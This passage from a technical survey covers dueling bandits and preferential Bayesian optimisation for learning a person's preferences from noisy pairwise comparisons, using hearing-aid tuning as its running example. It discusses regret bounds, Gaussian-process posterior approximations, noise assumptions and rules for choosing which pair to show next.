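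Self-duels, which compare an option with itself, suit a search engine but waste questions in a short tuning session. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) distinguishes strong regret, which is zero only when the best option is compared with itself, from weak regret, which is zero whenever the best option is one of the two shown. Weak regret fits a person who can use whichever option they prefer. Under weak regret, a learner that has found the best option can keep comparing it with others without adding regret.

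Sampling alone can keep picking an option that isn't the best. Wu and Liu give the example of an option that beats each of the others 50.1% of the time, while a second option always beats every option except the first. The second looks better in most imaginary tournaments, so without the optimistic exclusion step the algorithm might pick it for a long time. That step rarely took effect in their experiments.

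Wu and Liu prove that the regret of their algorithm, double Thompson sampling, grows no faster than K² · log T in general, and than K · log T + K² · log log T when a Condorcet winner exists. The leading terms again contain 1/Δ². In simulated duels between five search-ranking methods, the algorithm had lower regret than RUCB and the other algorithms they tested when there was a Condorcet winner. The test without a Condorcet winner is more relevant to noise, because some of its win probabilities were close to one half. In that test, the standard deviation of regret across runs was almost twice the mean for a competing algorithm, but 13% of the mean for an improved version of double Thompson sampling.

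### How much better an algorithm could do

*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) gives the first algorithm whose regret is within a constant factor of the best possible for any preference matrix with a Condorcet winner. The best possible regret is the sum of log T/Δ_i over all the losing options. The method runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm. Each copy chooses one of the two options and receives a penalty when its choice loses. Each copy's rewards shift as the other copy changes its choices, so the ordinary algorithm must also work with shifting rewards.

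When the aim is only to identify the Condorcet winner, the number of duels matters instead. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) shows that comparing every option with the winner can take more duels than necessary. Suppose B loses to A only 51% of the time but loses to D 90% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, it takes over 18,000 duels to settle A against B, but only 12 to show that B loses to D and so can't be the Condorcet winner. Because it isn't known at the start that D is a strong opponent for B, the algorithm also has to use duels to find one. Saad and colleagues prove that this trade-off between finding an opponent and confirming the result is unavoidable.

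Under strong stochastic transitivity, the shortcut doesn't work because no option can beat B more often than the best option does. The learner can still save duels by accepting either of two nearly equal favourites. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a knockout tournament that returns an option whose chance of losing to any other is at most 1/2 + ε. At a fixed confidence level, the tournament needs a number of duels proportional to K/ε², however close the best options are.

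### Options described by features

Contextual dueling bandits share evidence between similar options, as Gaussian-process methods do. They describe each option by d numbers and estimate how these determine its utility. The options may also change from round to round, as search results do with each query.

Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, describe a standard linear version, in which an option with features x has utility θ·x. Duels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the learner estimates the weights θ by logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. It discards options that are clearly worse than another, then shows the remaining pair whose difference in utility is most uncertain. Up to logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order

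d · √T / m

where m is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible range of utility differences. The number of options does not appear.

The slope matters because the learner observes wins but needs to know utilities. Where the curve is steep, a small change in utility visibly changes how often an option wins. On the flat part, the better option wins almost every time whether it is much better or enormously better. With the noise level set to 1, the factor 1/m grows quickly:

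| Largest difference in utility | Better option then wins | 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5 |
| 2 | 88% | 10 |
| 4 | 98% | 57 |
| 8 | 99.97% | about 3,000 |

If the largest difference in utility is fixed at 4, the factor in the bound is 42 at a noise level of 10 and 19 at a noise level of 2, but about 1,500 at a noise level of 0.5. Taken literally, the bound implies that the most reliable person is the hardest to learn from. This happens because the proof uses the flattest slope for every duel, although a learner that has found the good options mostly compares nearly equal ones, where the curve is steepest. *Recycling History* (2025), which proves a bound with the same factor for a related method, reports lower regret in simulations than the theory suggests. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating the factor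 as a harmless constant, since it grows exponentially with the range of utilities.

A lower bound gives a better idea of how much noise increases regret. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) flattens the whole logistic curve, which is the same as raising the noise level. The worst-case regret of any algorithm then rises at least in proportion to the noise level.

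The utility function may not be linear in the features. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) estimates it with a neural network trained on the duels so far. The first option in each duel has the highest predicted utility. The second maximises predicted utility plus a bonus for differing from the first, given what the learner has already seen. Another version replaces the bonus with a random draw, as in Thompson sampling.

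Verma and colleagues' regret bound also contains the factor 1/m and an effective dimension that measures how complex the learning problem is. They assume that utilities lie between −1 and 1, which keeps 1/m below 10 under the logistic model. The proof requires a very wide network, and the experiments use only synthetic data. The results support using a flexible utility function, but they don't show how it would perform with a few dozen answers from a real person.

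Wang, Sun and Li, in *Preference is More than Comparisons* (2026), assume no link function. They keep RUCB's win counts but also use each duel as evidence about similar pairs, which narrows the confidence intervals sooner. If the options are less alike than the algorithm assumes, this extra evidence can make its estimates less accurate. They analyse the trade-off between the amount of evidence and its relevance.

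### Exploring without showing only poor options

Showing uncertain pairs helps the algorithm learn but may be unpleasant for the user. Deb and colleagues score each option by its chance of beating the best one available, so the highest possible score is one half. At every point in the search, they require the total score of the better option in each pair shown to be at least a set fraction of what a trusted baseline, such as the system already in use, would have earned.

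Suppose the baseline has a score of 0.27 and the fraction is 90%. When the learner can't rule out that both options in a pair are terrible, it chooses a pair that includes the baseline instead. Each such round adds a little to a safety margin, and nine of them build enough margin for one round with a pair about which the learner can guarantee nothing. Exploration uses less of this margin as the learner becomes more certain.

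Ordinary bandit algorithms with this kind of constraint fall back on showing the baseline alone. The dueling equivalent, comparing the baseline with itself, would provide no information just when it is most needed. Deb and colleagues instead pair the baseline with the most informative option that could still be the best. They prove that the constraint holds throughout with high probability and that the extra regret doesn't grow with the number of rounds. However, the extra regret is proportional to 1/m², so the flat part of the link function increases regret even more here. In their synthetic experiments, the constrained algorithms never violated the constraint, while unconstrained ones violated it early on in nearly all settings.

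### Ten thousand judgments from crowd workers

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated duels. In *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, Yan, Luo and colleagues (2022) instead used crowd workers to find the best answers to 50 questions from TREC, an evaluation forum for search systems. Modern systems return so many relevant passages that the usual relevance grades no longer separate good passages from the best ones. A worker therefore saw two passages side by side and picked the better answer.

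For this use, an algorithm can't repeat one pair hundreds of times, because each repeat needs a different worker. It also has to handle passages that are equally good. Yan and colleagues first simulated several algorithms with 100 options and a limit of 1,000 duels. In the ordered case, the better option in each duel won with probability 75%. In the tied case, two equally good options each beat any of the other 98 with the same probability, and those 98 were tied with one another.

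The candidates included double Thompson sampling and MergeDTS, a variant that works through the options in small batches. Another, Round-Efficient Dueling Bandits, pairs options at random and eliminates the weaker ones. The last was a pruning method that Clarke and colleagues published in 2021. It pairs each option with at least seven random opponents and drops those that win less than half their duels. Once nine or fewer remain, it compares every pair and returns the option or options with the most wins. The table shows results from 1,000 runs per case, and its last two columns come from the ordered case.

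| Algorithm | Found the best, ordered case | Found at least one winner, tied case | Duels used | Most judgments of any one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | 12.4% | 71.7% | 1,000 | 4–24 |
| MergeDTS | 10.8% | 63.9% | 1,000 | 31–93 |
| Round-Efficient | 14.1% | 76.9% | 1,000 | 2–5 |
| Pruning | 50.2% | 76.0% | 599–759 | 2–5 |
| Pruning, final round repeated | 51.0% | 81.4% | 624–781 | 3–6 |

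The ordered case was harder, even though it satisfies the algorithms' assumptions. With a gap of 0.25, Hoeffding's inequality requires 30 duels per pair, so confirming the best option against all 99 others would take 2,970 duels. The second-best option also wins almost as often against the other options as the best does, so only their direct duels separate them clearly. Pruning did best partly because it could return several options tied for first place, which it did in about half of its runs. The comparison is a little unfair to double Thompson sampling and MergeDTS, which are designed for low regret over long periods, but it still shows that a good long-run regret bound is a poor predictor of performance when few duels are available.

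Yan and colleagues therefore used pruning with a repeated final round for the real study. Each task had ten pairs for the algorithm and three test pairs, each showing a known good answer beside an off-topic passage. They discarded the data of workers who got fewer than 75% of the test pairs right. Because the test pairs were easy, this filter would catch inattention and misunderstanding but not the errors people make on close pairs. The study collected 10,697 usable judgments at about 36 cents each.

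The close comparisons were noisy. When the final round was repeated, the two rounds shared a best answer for only 22 of the 50 questions. At most nine passages were left by then, so each passage's score in a round depended on no more than eight judgments. Some of the disagreement must come from mistakes and some from real differences of opinion between workers, but the data can't separate the two. Combining the rounds reduced the number of passages tied for best from 75 to 66.

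After the study, Yan and colleagues discovered that the collection contained exact copies of some passages, so workers had sometimes chosen between identical texts. The copies provided a further test, since a reliable method should also rank copies of a top answer near the top. For ten questions, the top answer had a copy and the pool was large enough to need pruning. Of the 12 copies for these questions, 9 reached the top five. The other three were eliminated during pruning, two of them after reaching the upper half. Random opponents and a few wrong choices by workers can evidently remove an excellent option early, and pruned options are not reconsidered.

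The best answers were still useful for comparing search systems. Yan and colleagues ranked 63 submissions by how high they placed these answers, and this ranking had a rank correlation above 0.8 with one based on all the preference judgments. The correlation was below 0.5 when they instead used the single relevant passage that an existing dataset lists for most questions. Some of the agreement is built in, because the best answers came from the same judgments as the ranking used for comparison. Averaging over 50 questions also helps, since a wrong winner on one question has little effect on the overall ranking. Such averaging can't help a person tuning their own hearing aid, who has only one winner to find.

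## Inferring a utility function with a Gaussian process

If a hearing-aid wearer answers only 24 duels, the learner has too little data to estimate win rates. A Gaussian process can still learn from these answers, but only by assuming how quickly the wearer's liking changes from one setting to the next and how noisy the answers are. The assumed noise largely determines how much one wrong answer distorts the estimate.

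### The kernel

A Gaussian process treats the utilities of any finite list of settings as jointly Gaussian. Their prior mean is usually zero everywhere. This costs nothing, because adding the same amount to every utility leaves the differences between them unchanged, and duels depend only on differences. The kernel gives the covariance between the utilities of any two settings. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

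k(x, x′) = σ_k² · exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) )

Here σ_k² is the prior variance of each utility, and the length-scale ℓ controls how far apart two options can be for evidence about one to inform the estimate of the other. Benavoli and Azzimonti set ℓ to 1.5 degrees in an example about a person's favourite room temperature. The utilities of 18 and 19 degrees then have a correlation of 0.80, which drops to 0.41 for 18 and 20 degrees and to less than 0.01 for 18 and 23.

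When a setting has several parts, each part can have its own length-scale. For a hearing aid, a long length-scale for bass and a short one for treble would mean that small changes in treble matter much more to the wearer than small changes in bass.

### From answers to a posterior

Each duel multiplies the prior by the probability of the answer that the person gave. With the probit link, the posterior is

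p(u | answers) ∝ p(u) · Π Φ( (u(winner) − u(loser)) / √v )

where the product runs over all the duels and v is the variance of the noise added to the difference in utility. If each option has its own error with standard deviation s, as in Thurstone's model, then v = 2s².

If people could give numerical ratings with Gaussian errors, the posterior would also be Gaussian, because the product of two bell curves is another bell curve. But a duel contributes an S-curve. It makes functions that rank the loser far above the winner much less probable, but its value is almost the same whether the winner is clearly better or enormously better. Multiplying by the S-curve therefore cuts down one side of the bell and leaves the other almost intact. When v = 0, the S-curve becomes a step, and the posterior is the prior without the functions that contradict any answer.

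This lopsided shape makes the calculation difficult. The normalising constant is an integral with one dimension per duel, and it has no general formula.

### What one surprising answer does

For a single duel, the new mean does have an exact formula, provided that the belief beforehand is Gaussian. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derive it by noting that the person picks B over A exactly when u(B) − u(A) plus the noise is positive. Observing the answer therefore means conditioning a Gaussian variable on an inequality. For any setting x,

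new mean of u(x) = old mean + [φ(τ) / Φ(τ)] · Cov( u(x), u(B) − u(A) ) / √(V + v)

where V is the variance of u(B) − u(A) before the duel, φ is the standard Gaussian density, and τ is the expected value of u(B) − u(A) divided by √(V + v). Wu and Gardner write the formula for v = 1, and other values follow by rescaling the utilities.

Suppose the beliefs about A and B are independent with variance 1 each, so V = 2. The learner expects A to be better by 2, but the person picks B. With v = 1:

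- τ = −2/√3 = −1.15, and Φ(τ) = 0.12, so the learner gave this answer a 12% chance.
- φ(τ)/Φ(τ) = 1.65. This factor is larger for more surprising answers.
- The covariance of u(B) − u(A) with itself is 2, so the expected difference moves towards B by 1.65 × 2/√3 = 1.91.

A's expected lead falls from 2 to 0.09. The table shows the results for other values of v, along with the probability that A is really better, which was 92% before the duel.

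| Assumed v | Chance given to a vote for B | A's expected lead after a vote for B | Probability that A is better after a vote for B | A's expected lead after a vote for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27% | 1.27 | 83% | 2.28 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.09 | 55% | 2.27 |
| 0 | 8% | −0.64 | 0% | 2.23 |

If the learner assumes no noise, one mistaken choice of B over A reverses their ranking. Later duels can't correct the error, because the learner has ruled out every utility function in which A is better. If the person then picks A over B, no function fits both answers, and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero. Benavoli and Azzimonti therefore restrict their noise-free model to people whose answers never contradict one another.

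Assuming a lot of noise reduces the harm from a wrong answer but also slows learning from a correct one. If B really is better, the learner with v = 9 would still put A ahead by 1.27 and would need several more votes for B to change the order. The assumed noise barely changes the effect of a vote for A, since the learner already predicted that answer. The choice of v therefore matters most for surprising answers, which include both the most informative corrections and the worst mistakes.

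### Settings the person never sees

The covariance term in Wu and Gardner's formula also updates the estimated utilities of settings that were not in the duel. Take a third setting, C, whose utility has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with B's but none with A's. With v = 1, the vote for B raises B's expected utility by 0.95, lowers A's by 0.95 and raises C's by 0.76, although the person has never tried C. A mistaken vote for B would therefore make the estimate for C wrong as well.

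A first duel doesn't change the expected utility of the setting halfway between its two options. If the options are 19 and 21 degrees, the utility of 20 degrees is equally correlated with both, so the two covariances in the formula cancel out. The answer shows which way the utility function slopes between 19 and 21, but not how high it is in the middle. To find a peak, a learner has to combine duels that point towards it from different sides.

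Benavoli and Azzimonti show how such evidence accumulates by simulating a person who chose between whole-degree temperatures from 10 to 25 and preferred 20 degrees to 18. After 19 error-free duels, none of which included 18 degrees, the posterior was inconclusive about that preference. After 40 duels, it gave the preference a probability close to 1, even though the person had never compared those two temperatures. The results were the same when noise made 2 of the first 19 answers wrong. This is encouraging, but the problem has only one dimension and 16 options. A wearer with three frequency bands and 24 duels provides much less evidence about each region.

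### Approximating the posterior

After several duels, the learner has to approximate the posterior over utility functions. In the original 2005 method, Chu and Ghahramani used the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable utility function and fits a Gaussian around it, with a width that matches the curvature of the posterior at its peak. They proved that finding the peak is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck on a lower peak. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct settings, but 24 duels involve at most 48 settings, which a computer can handle easily. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still uses the method and extends it to estimate the slope and curvature of the utility function as well as its value.

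The trouble with Laplace is that the peak of a lopsided distribution can be far from its mean. Applying it to the vote for B above gives the following estimates of A's lead, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Assumed v | Exact posterior | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.27 (1.31) | 1.28 (1.31) |
| 1 | 0.09 (0.95) | 0.17 (0.92) |
| 0.01 | −0.63 (0.57) | −0.16 (0.23) |

With a lot of noise, the S-curve is so gradual that the posterior stays almost Gaussian, and the Laplace approximation is very accurate. It is least reliable with almost no noise, when the learner gives each answer the most weight. It then gives only a quarter of B's true expected lead and less than half of the true uncertainty.

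Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga showed in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) that with a Gaussian-process prior and a probit link, the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process, which has extra parameters for asymmetry. Benavoli and Azzimonti consider Gaussian approximations of this posterior, including Laplace, inaccurate because a Gaussian lacks these parameters.

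Two other approximations also produce a Gaussian but choose it differently. Expectation propagation replaces each duel's S-curve with a Gaussian factor and adjusts the factors in turn. For a single duel it matches the exact mean and variance, so its errors would be zero in the table above. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) describes expectation propagation as more accurate than Laplace but slower in practice, and uses Laplace. According to *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019), expectation propagation is also not guaranteed to converge.

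Variational inference searches for the Gaussian closest to the true posterior, usually as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Its main advantage is that it scales to large datasets, because it combines well with inducing points, a limited set of settings that stand in for the full data. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* uses this combination because the usual methods take eight times as long when the data double. That slowdown matters with thousands of judgments from a crowd, but not with 24 from one person. Wu and Gardner also use variational inference, with at most 200 inducing points.

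The evidence on expectation propagation is mixed. *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification* found it surprisingly close to a careful sampling method and better than Laplace. This should be relevant to duels, because Benavoli and Azzimonti show that learning from them with a probit link is equivalent to classifying pairs of options. But Takeno, Nomura and Karasuyama tested expectation propagation and Laplace on preference data in *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2023), and found that these Gaussian approximations can predict the outcomes of duels poorly, evidently even when they get the average utilities about right.

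Using the exact posterior avoids these errors but still requires sampling, because the formula for a skew Gaussian process contains the same intractable integral. Benavoli and Azzimonti use linear elliptical slice sampling. In the noise-free case, the sampler starts from a set of utilities that agrees with all the answers and draws a second set from the prior. It then traces an ellipse through the two, finds the parts of the ellipse that agree with every answer, and picks a random point from those parts, so no draws are rejected. For noisy answers, the same sampler draws the hidden noisy differences that produced them.

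Sampling can still be slow when the algorithm has to evaluate thousands of possible pairs between questions. Takeno and colleagues propose a shortcut called the hallucination believer. It draws one plausible set of the hidden values behind the answers and treats them as observed, which leaves an ordinary Gaussian process that is quick to work with. The logistic link has no such exact form, so a method that uses it needs an approximation or a more general sampler.

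### Setting the kernel and the noise

All these methods need values for the length-scales, the prior variance and the noise v. Since duels don't determine the scale of the utilities, many implementations fix v and let the prior variance vary.

The simplest approach is to choose the remaining values in advance, as Benavoli and Azzimonti do with the 1.5-degree length-scale. This works if earlier users or pilot tests show how quickly preferences change. But a fixed noise setting can be wrong for a particular person. In one of Wu and Gardner's simulations, the answers contained no errors, but their rule for choosing pairs used v = 1. Under that setting, answers to close pairs would be noisy, so the rule avoided them. After 50 duels its recommendation fell short of the best option by 0.0191, compared with 0.0182 for a rule that ignores noise. The difference was tiny, but assuming too much noise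 is also safer than assuming too little.

The second approach is to fit the values to the answers. The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model gives to all of the observed answers, averaged over the utility functions in its prior:

p(answers | θ) = ∫ p(answers | u, θ) · p(u | θ) du

where θ stands for the kernel and noise settings. A kernel that allows very rough functions can fit almost any answers, but it spreads its probability over so many possibilities that it gives little to the ones that occurred. An overly smooth kernel gives low probability to answers that reveal a sharp peak. Chu and Ghahramani estimate this integral with the Laplace approximation and adjust θ to maximise it. Any error in the approximation can therefore also affect the choice of settings.

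The third approach averages over the possible values of θ instead of choosing one. Chu and Ghahramani call this the full Bayesian treatment but warn that it may take too much computation, though it's more practical now. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2026) describes how to draw utilities and θ from their joint posterior, predict a new option's utility from each draw, and pool the predictions. If the answers fit both a smooth function with noise and a rough one without it, the pooled predictions include both possibilities and are suitably uncertain, whereas using only the best-fitting θ would discard one of them.

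### When few answers have to settle both

With only a few duels, it can be impossible to tell errors from real changes in preference. Suppose a wearer prefers more treble at one bass level and less at a slightly different level. One answer may be a mistake, or the wearer's taste may differ between the two levels.

These explanations can fit the same answers equally well. Suppose the wearer answers two duels, and the two options in each have independent prior utilities with variance 1. A smooth, noisy model has a correlation of 0.9 between the true utility differences in the two duels, and v = 1. A rougher model has a correlation of 0.6 and no noise. Both give a 70% chance that the wearer's two answers point the same way. The marginal likelihood is therefore the same for both models whatever the wearer answers, so fitting cannot distinguish them.

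Repeating the same duel would help distinguish the models. The two answers would agree with 73% probability under the noisy model and 100% under the noise-free model. One contradiction would rule out the noise-free model, but each agreement favours it by a factor of only 1.37. It would take matching answers on ten unrelated pairs to favour the noise-free model by more than 20 to 1. Testing those pairs twice would use 20 of the wearer's 24 duels and reveal little about where the best setting is. This is a good reason to design search algorithms that avoid repeats, but it leaves their data poorly suited to estimating noise.

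The first duel doesn't help in choosing the kernel or noise settings, because a zero-mean prior gives each option an even chance whatever those settings are. If a session consists of 12 duels between 24 different options, the answers can't contradict one another, so some sufficiently rough function fits all 12 without error.

If the fitted noise is too low and the length-scale too short, mistaken answers produce false peaks and dips in the posterior, and each answer has too little effect on the estimates for neighbouring settings. The search may then use its remaining questions around a peak that doesn't exist. If the fitted noise is too high and the length-scale too long, the posterior smooths away a narrow region that the person really likes. When the model is refitted after each answer, it may also switch between these two fits, which changes the estimates everywhere at once.

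Prior distributions over the settings make these swings less likely. Wu and Gardner put Gamma distributions on the length-scales and the prior variance, which discourages extreme values unless the answers strongly support them. This seems sensible for short sessions, although the result then depends heavily on the priors.

Another solution is to get information about the shape from somewhere else. Theiner and colleagues tuned the driving style of an autonomous car, where each comparison requires an experiment with a person but a simulation can provide numerical scores cheaply. One of their models writes the person's utility as

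u(x) = ρ · g(x) + δ(x)

where g is the simulated score, ρ is a scaling factor and δ is a correction with its own Gaussian process. The many scores determine g, so the duels only have to show how the person's taste differs from it. Adding the scores greatly reduced the number of experiments that involved a person. The benefit depends on how closely the simulated score follows what people like, and such a score may be hard to find for the sound of a restaurant.

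### Trees and models of pairs

A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel suits preferences that change gradually. *DT-PBO* (2025) instead uses a decision tree, which divides the settings into regions at thresholds such as "treble above step 7" and gives each region one utility. To choose a threshold, the algorithm counts how often the winner falls on one side and the loser on the other. If the winner is above the threshold and the loser below it in 6 of 10 duels, the reverse is true in 1, and both options fall on the same side in 3, the threshold scores |6 − 1|/10 = 0.5. The algorithm splits the settings at the threshold with the highest score, then repeats this within each part, using only duels in which both options fall inside that part.

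The regions' utilities have independent Gaussian priors, and the method updates them with the same probit link and Laplace approximation as before. Evidence about one setting applies equally to every setting in its region, instead of weakening with distance. A duel between two settings in the same region does not change the estimates, because the model gives each an equal chance of winning.

*DT-PBO* compares the tree with two Gaussian-process methods, one using the Laplace approximation and the other a skew Gaussian process. The tests used eight functions with two to six dimensions, error-free answers, and 220 duels per search. The tree did worse on two smooth functions, about as well on three others, and better on three with many local peaks. The tree also relies on Laplace, yet it sometimes beat the skew process, whose inference is more accurate, so for those functions the assumption about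 the function's shape evidently mattered more than the accuracy of the inference. The tree was 10 to 400 times faster, but it struggled with smooth functions in higher dimensions.

The tree's other advantage is that a person can read it. In a test with people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the tree showed which features, such as oiliness or seafood, separated the kinds a person liked from the rest. Its accuracy in predicting choices involving unseen sushi was 89%, almost the same as a Gaussian process's. A hearing-aid wearer could use such a tree to notice that the algorithm had inferred the wrong preference from an answer, which would be hard to see from a posterior over 2,197 settings.

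Every model so far assigns utilities to single options, so it has to treat a cycle of choices as the result of at least one error. A model of pairs instead gives each pair a score q(x, y), which is positive when the person prefers x to y. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a kernel by Pahikkala and colleagues that ensures q(x, y) = −q(y, x) but allows cycles, so it could represent a person whose preferences really are cyclic. With this kernel, a preference for A over B and for B over C no longer implies one for A over C, so the person may have to compare A and C as well.

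## Choosing the next pair to show

With only 24 questions to ask a hearing-aid wearer, the acquisition function should give its highest scores to pairs whose answers will teach the algorithm something useful. The pair whose answer is hardest to predict isn't always one of these. An answer can be hard to predict because the algorithm knows little about the options, or because the wearer finds them almost equally good and will more or less guess.

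### Two kinds of uncertainty about an answer

Fauvel and Chalk (2021), in *Efficient exploration in binary and preferential Bayesian optimization*, separate two causes of uncertainty about a user's answer. Epistemic (reducible) uncertainty comes from not knowing the utility function, and more answers can remove it. Aleatoric (irreducible) uncertainty is the randomness that would remain in the answer even if the learner knew the utility function exactly.

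Let g = u(x) − u(y), and let the noise in the difference have variance v = 1, so that x wins with probability Φ(g). If the answer counts as 1 when x wins and 0 when y wins, its variance splits into two parts:

Var(answer) = Var[Φ(g)] + E[ Φ(g) · (1 − Φ(g)) ]

The first part, which is reducible, measures how much the win probability varies across the utility functions the learner still considers possible. The second part is irreducible and is largest when the learner believes the win probability is close to one half. González and colleagues had already used the first part to choose duels but estimated it by random sampling. Fauvel and Chalk found an exact formula for it when the belief about g is Gaussian.

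Suppose option A has the highest expected utility so far, and the algorithm is considering three opponents:

| Opponent | A's expected lead | Variance of the lead | Total uncertainty | Reducible | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, familiar and about as good | 0 | 0.04 | 0.250 | 0.006 | 0.244 |
| C, unfamiliar and probably worse | 1 | 2 | 0.202 | 0.090 | 0.112 |
| D, unfamiliar and probably much worse | 4 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

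A rule that picks the pair with the least predictable answer would compare A with B, although A's duel with C has about 15 times as much reducible uncertainty. It would also keep choosing this pair because, as González and colleagues point out, the answer to a near-tie stays unpredictable however many times the person gives it. It could even compare A with itself, since both answers are equally likely. Comparing A with D would reveal little because A will almost certainly win, even though the size of A's lead over D is as uncertain as its lead over C.

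The split depends on how much noise the learner assumes. For two unfamiliar options with the same expected utility and a variance of 2 in their difference, the total is 0.25. The reducible part is 0.116 if the learner assumes v = 1 and 0.029 if it assumes v = 9. A learner that assumes no noise treats the whole total as reducible, both for this pair and for the near-tie between A and B. A learner that underestimates the noise will therefore waste questions on near-ties, even if its rule is designed to avoid them.

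Entropy can replace variance as the measure of uncertainty. The reducible part is then the mutual information between the answer and the utility function, and Fauvel and Chalk found that it behaves much like the variance version. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses a narrower score, the mutual information between the next answer and the highest utility of any option. This avoids asking about details of the utility function that don't affect its peak. In that method, the person compares each new option with the previous one and can say they are indifferent, so the score accounts for three possible answers.

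Most rules also favour options that already look good, because simply choosing the pair with the most reducible uncertainty would often mean comparing two unfamiliar options that are both likely to be bad.

### Expected improvement and Thompson sampling

Expected improvement comes from ordinary Bayesian optimisation, where each trial returns a measurement. In the version that Brochu and colleagues adapted to duels, the first option is the incumbent, which is the option with the highest expected utility among those already shown. The second maximises

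EI(x) = E[ max(u(x) − μ*, 0) ]

where μ* is the incumbent's expected utility. The score averages the possible gains over the incumbent and counts losses as zero.

This formula treats the incumbent's utility as a measured value. But duels reveal only differences in utility, and *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) notes that uncertainty about the utility function remains high even at options the person has tried. Suppose the incumbent has an expected utility of 1 and a new option has 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.8. The new option scores 0.13. The incumbent scores 0.32, because its utility might be higher than its mean, so the algorithm pairs the incumbent with itself. Fauvel and Chalk think such self-duels probably explain why this rule did only slightly better than random pairs in their tests.

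In 2014, Nielsen and colleagues developed a version for hearing aids that replaces μ* with the incumbent's uncertain utility. Fauvel and Chalk call it bivariate expected improvement. Under this version, a self-duel scores zero, and the new option scores 0.24 if the two utilities are independent. Neither version accounts for errors in the next answer, so noise affects the scores only through the posterior.

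Thompson sampling draws a utility function at random from the posterior and shows the option that is best under it. For a duel, *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization* (Siivola, Dhaka and colleagues, 2020) makes a separate draw for each option, much as double Thompson sampling does for a fixed list. Each draw picks an option with probability equal to the posterior probability that it is best. More noise leaves the posterior wider, so the draws vary more and the search explores for longer. But because the two draws are independent, they may pick nearly identical options, which gives the person another near-tie.

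González and colleagues avoid this by drawing only the first option at random and choosing the second for its reducible uncertainty. For the random draw, they rank options by average chance of beating a random opponent. Calculating this average requires integrating over all the options, which *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes as impractical for problems with even a moderate number of dimensions.

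### A champion and an uncertain challenger

Fauvel and Chalk's own rule, Maximally Uncertain Challenge, chooses the two options for different purposes. The champion x₁ is the option with the highest expected utility. The challenger x₂ is the one whose duel with the champion has the most reducible uncertainty:

x₂ = argmax Var[ Φ(u(x₁) − u(x)) ]

In the example above, A is the champion and C is the challenger. The rule avoids pairs already known to be nearly tied, because their reducible uncertainty is small, and it avoids challengers that are almost certain to lose. It doesn't need a separate setting to balance exploration against exploitation.

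Fauvel and Chalk compared nine rules on 34 test functions, with 40 runs of 80 duels on each. For every function, a rule earned a point for each rival that it outranked. Four of the rules differ only in how they choose each option, which makes it possible to see what each choice contributes:

| First option | Challenger with most reducible uncertainty | Challenger from Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
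| Highest expected utility | 141 | 101 |
| From Thompson sampling | 106 | 66 |

Both parts of Maximally Uncertain Challenge appear to help. Bivariate expected improvement scored 111 points, the older version of expected improvement 23, and random pairs 21. These points are based on rankings, so they don't show how much better the final recommendations were.

Dueling UCB, a rule from Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, also scored 141, tying for first place. This is the result that fits least well with Fauvel and Chalk's argument. Dueling UCB uses the same champion but picks the challenger with the highest optimistic estimate of utility, without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Separating them is clearly better than choosing the challenger at random from the posterior, but these tests don't show that it is better than using the optimistic estimate. Every rule also had an unusual advantage,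 because Fauvel and Chalk fitted the kernel to 1,000 values of each test function in advance. A learner with 24 answers from one person would have far less information about the function's shape.

### The expected utility of the best option

Another approach scores a pair by the utility of whichever option turns out to be better:

EUBO(x, y) = E[ max(u(x), u(y)) ]

Lin and colleagues proposed this score, the expected utility of the best option, in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022). They used it for problems where a person compares measured outcomes, such as a car's speed and fuel consumption, and the algorithm then looks for a design that produces outcomes the person likes. Astudillo and colleagues applied it directly to preferential Bayesian optimisation and extended it to questions with q options, hence the name qEUBO.

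The score equals the expected utility of x plus the expected gain from switching to y when y is better. In the example, pairing A with B adds 0.080 to A's expected utility, pairing it with C adds 0.200 and pairing it with D adds 0.001, so the algorithm shows A and C. If the first option must be the winner of the previous duel, the rule reduces to Nielsen and colleagues' version of expected improvement. Without that restriction, it chooses both options together.

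The score is calculated as if the person always picks the better option, making that option's utility available after the duel. Astudillo and colleagues prove how large the loss from this simplification can be.

The first theorem assumes that the user answers without error. Let V(x, y) be the expected utility of the option the learner will recommend after one more duel between x and y. A rule is one-step optimal if it always chooses the pair with the highest V. The theorem shows that any pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest V, for any prior over utility functions.

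The proof has two steps. First, V is at least as large as EUBO for every pair, because the learner can always recommend the winner of an error-free duel. Second, for any pair, the options the learner would recommend after each possible answer form a pair whose EUBO is at least as large as the original pair's V. The highest EUBO and the highest V are therefore equal. This is useful because V is hard to calculate in general, while EUBO has a simple formula for pairs when the posterior is Gaussian.

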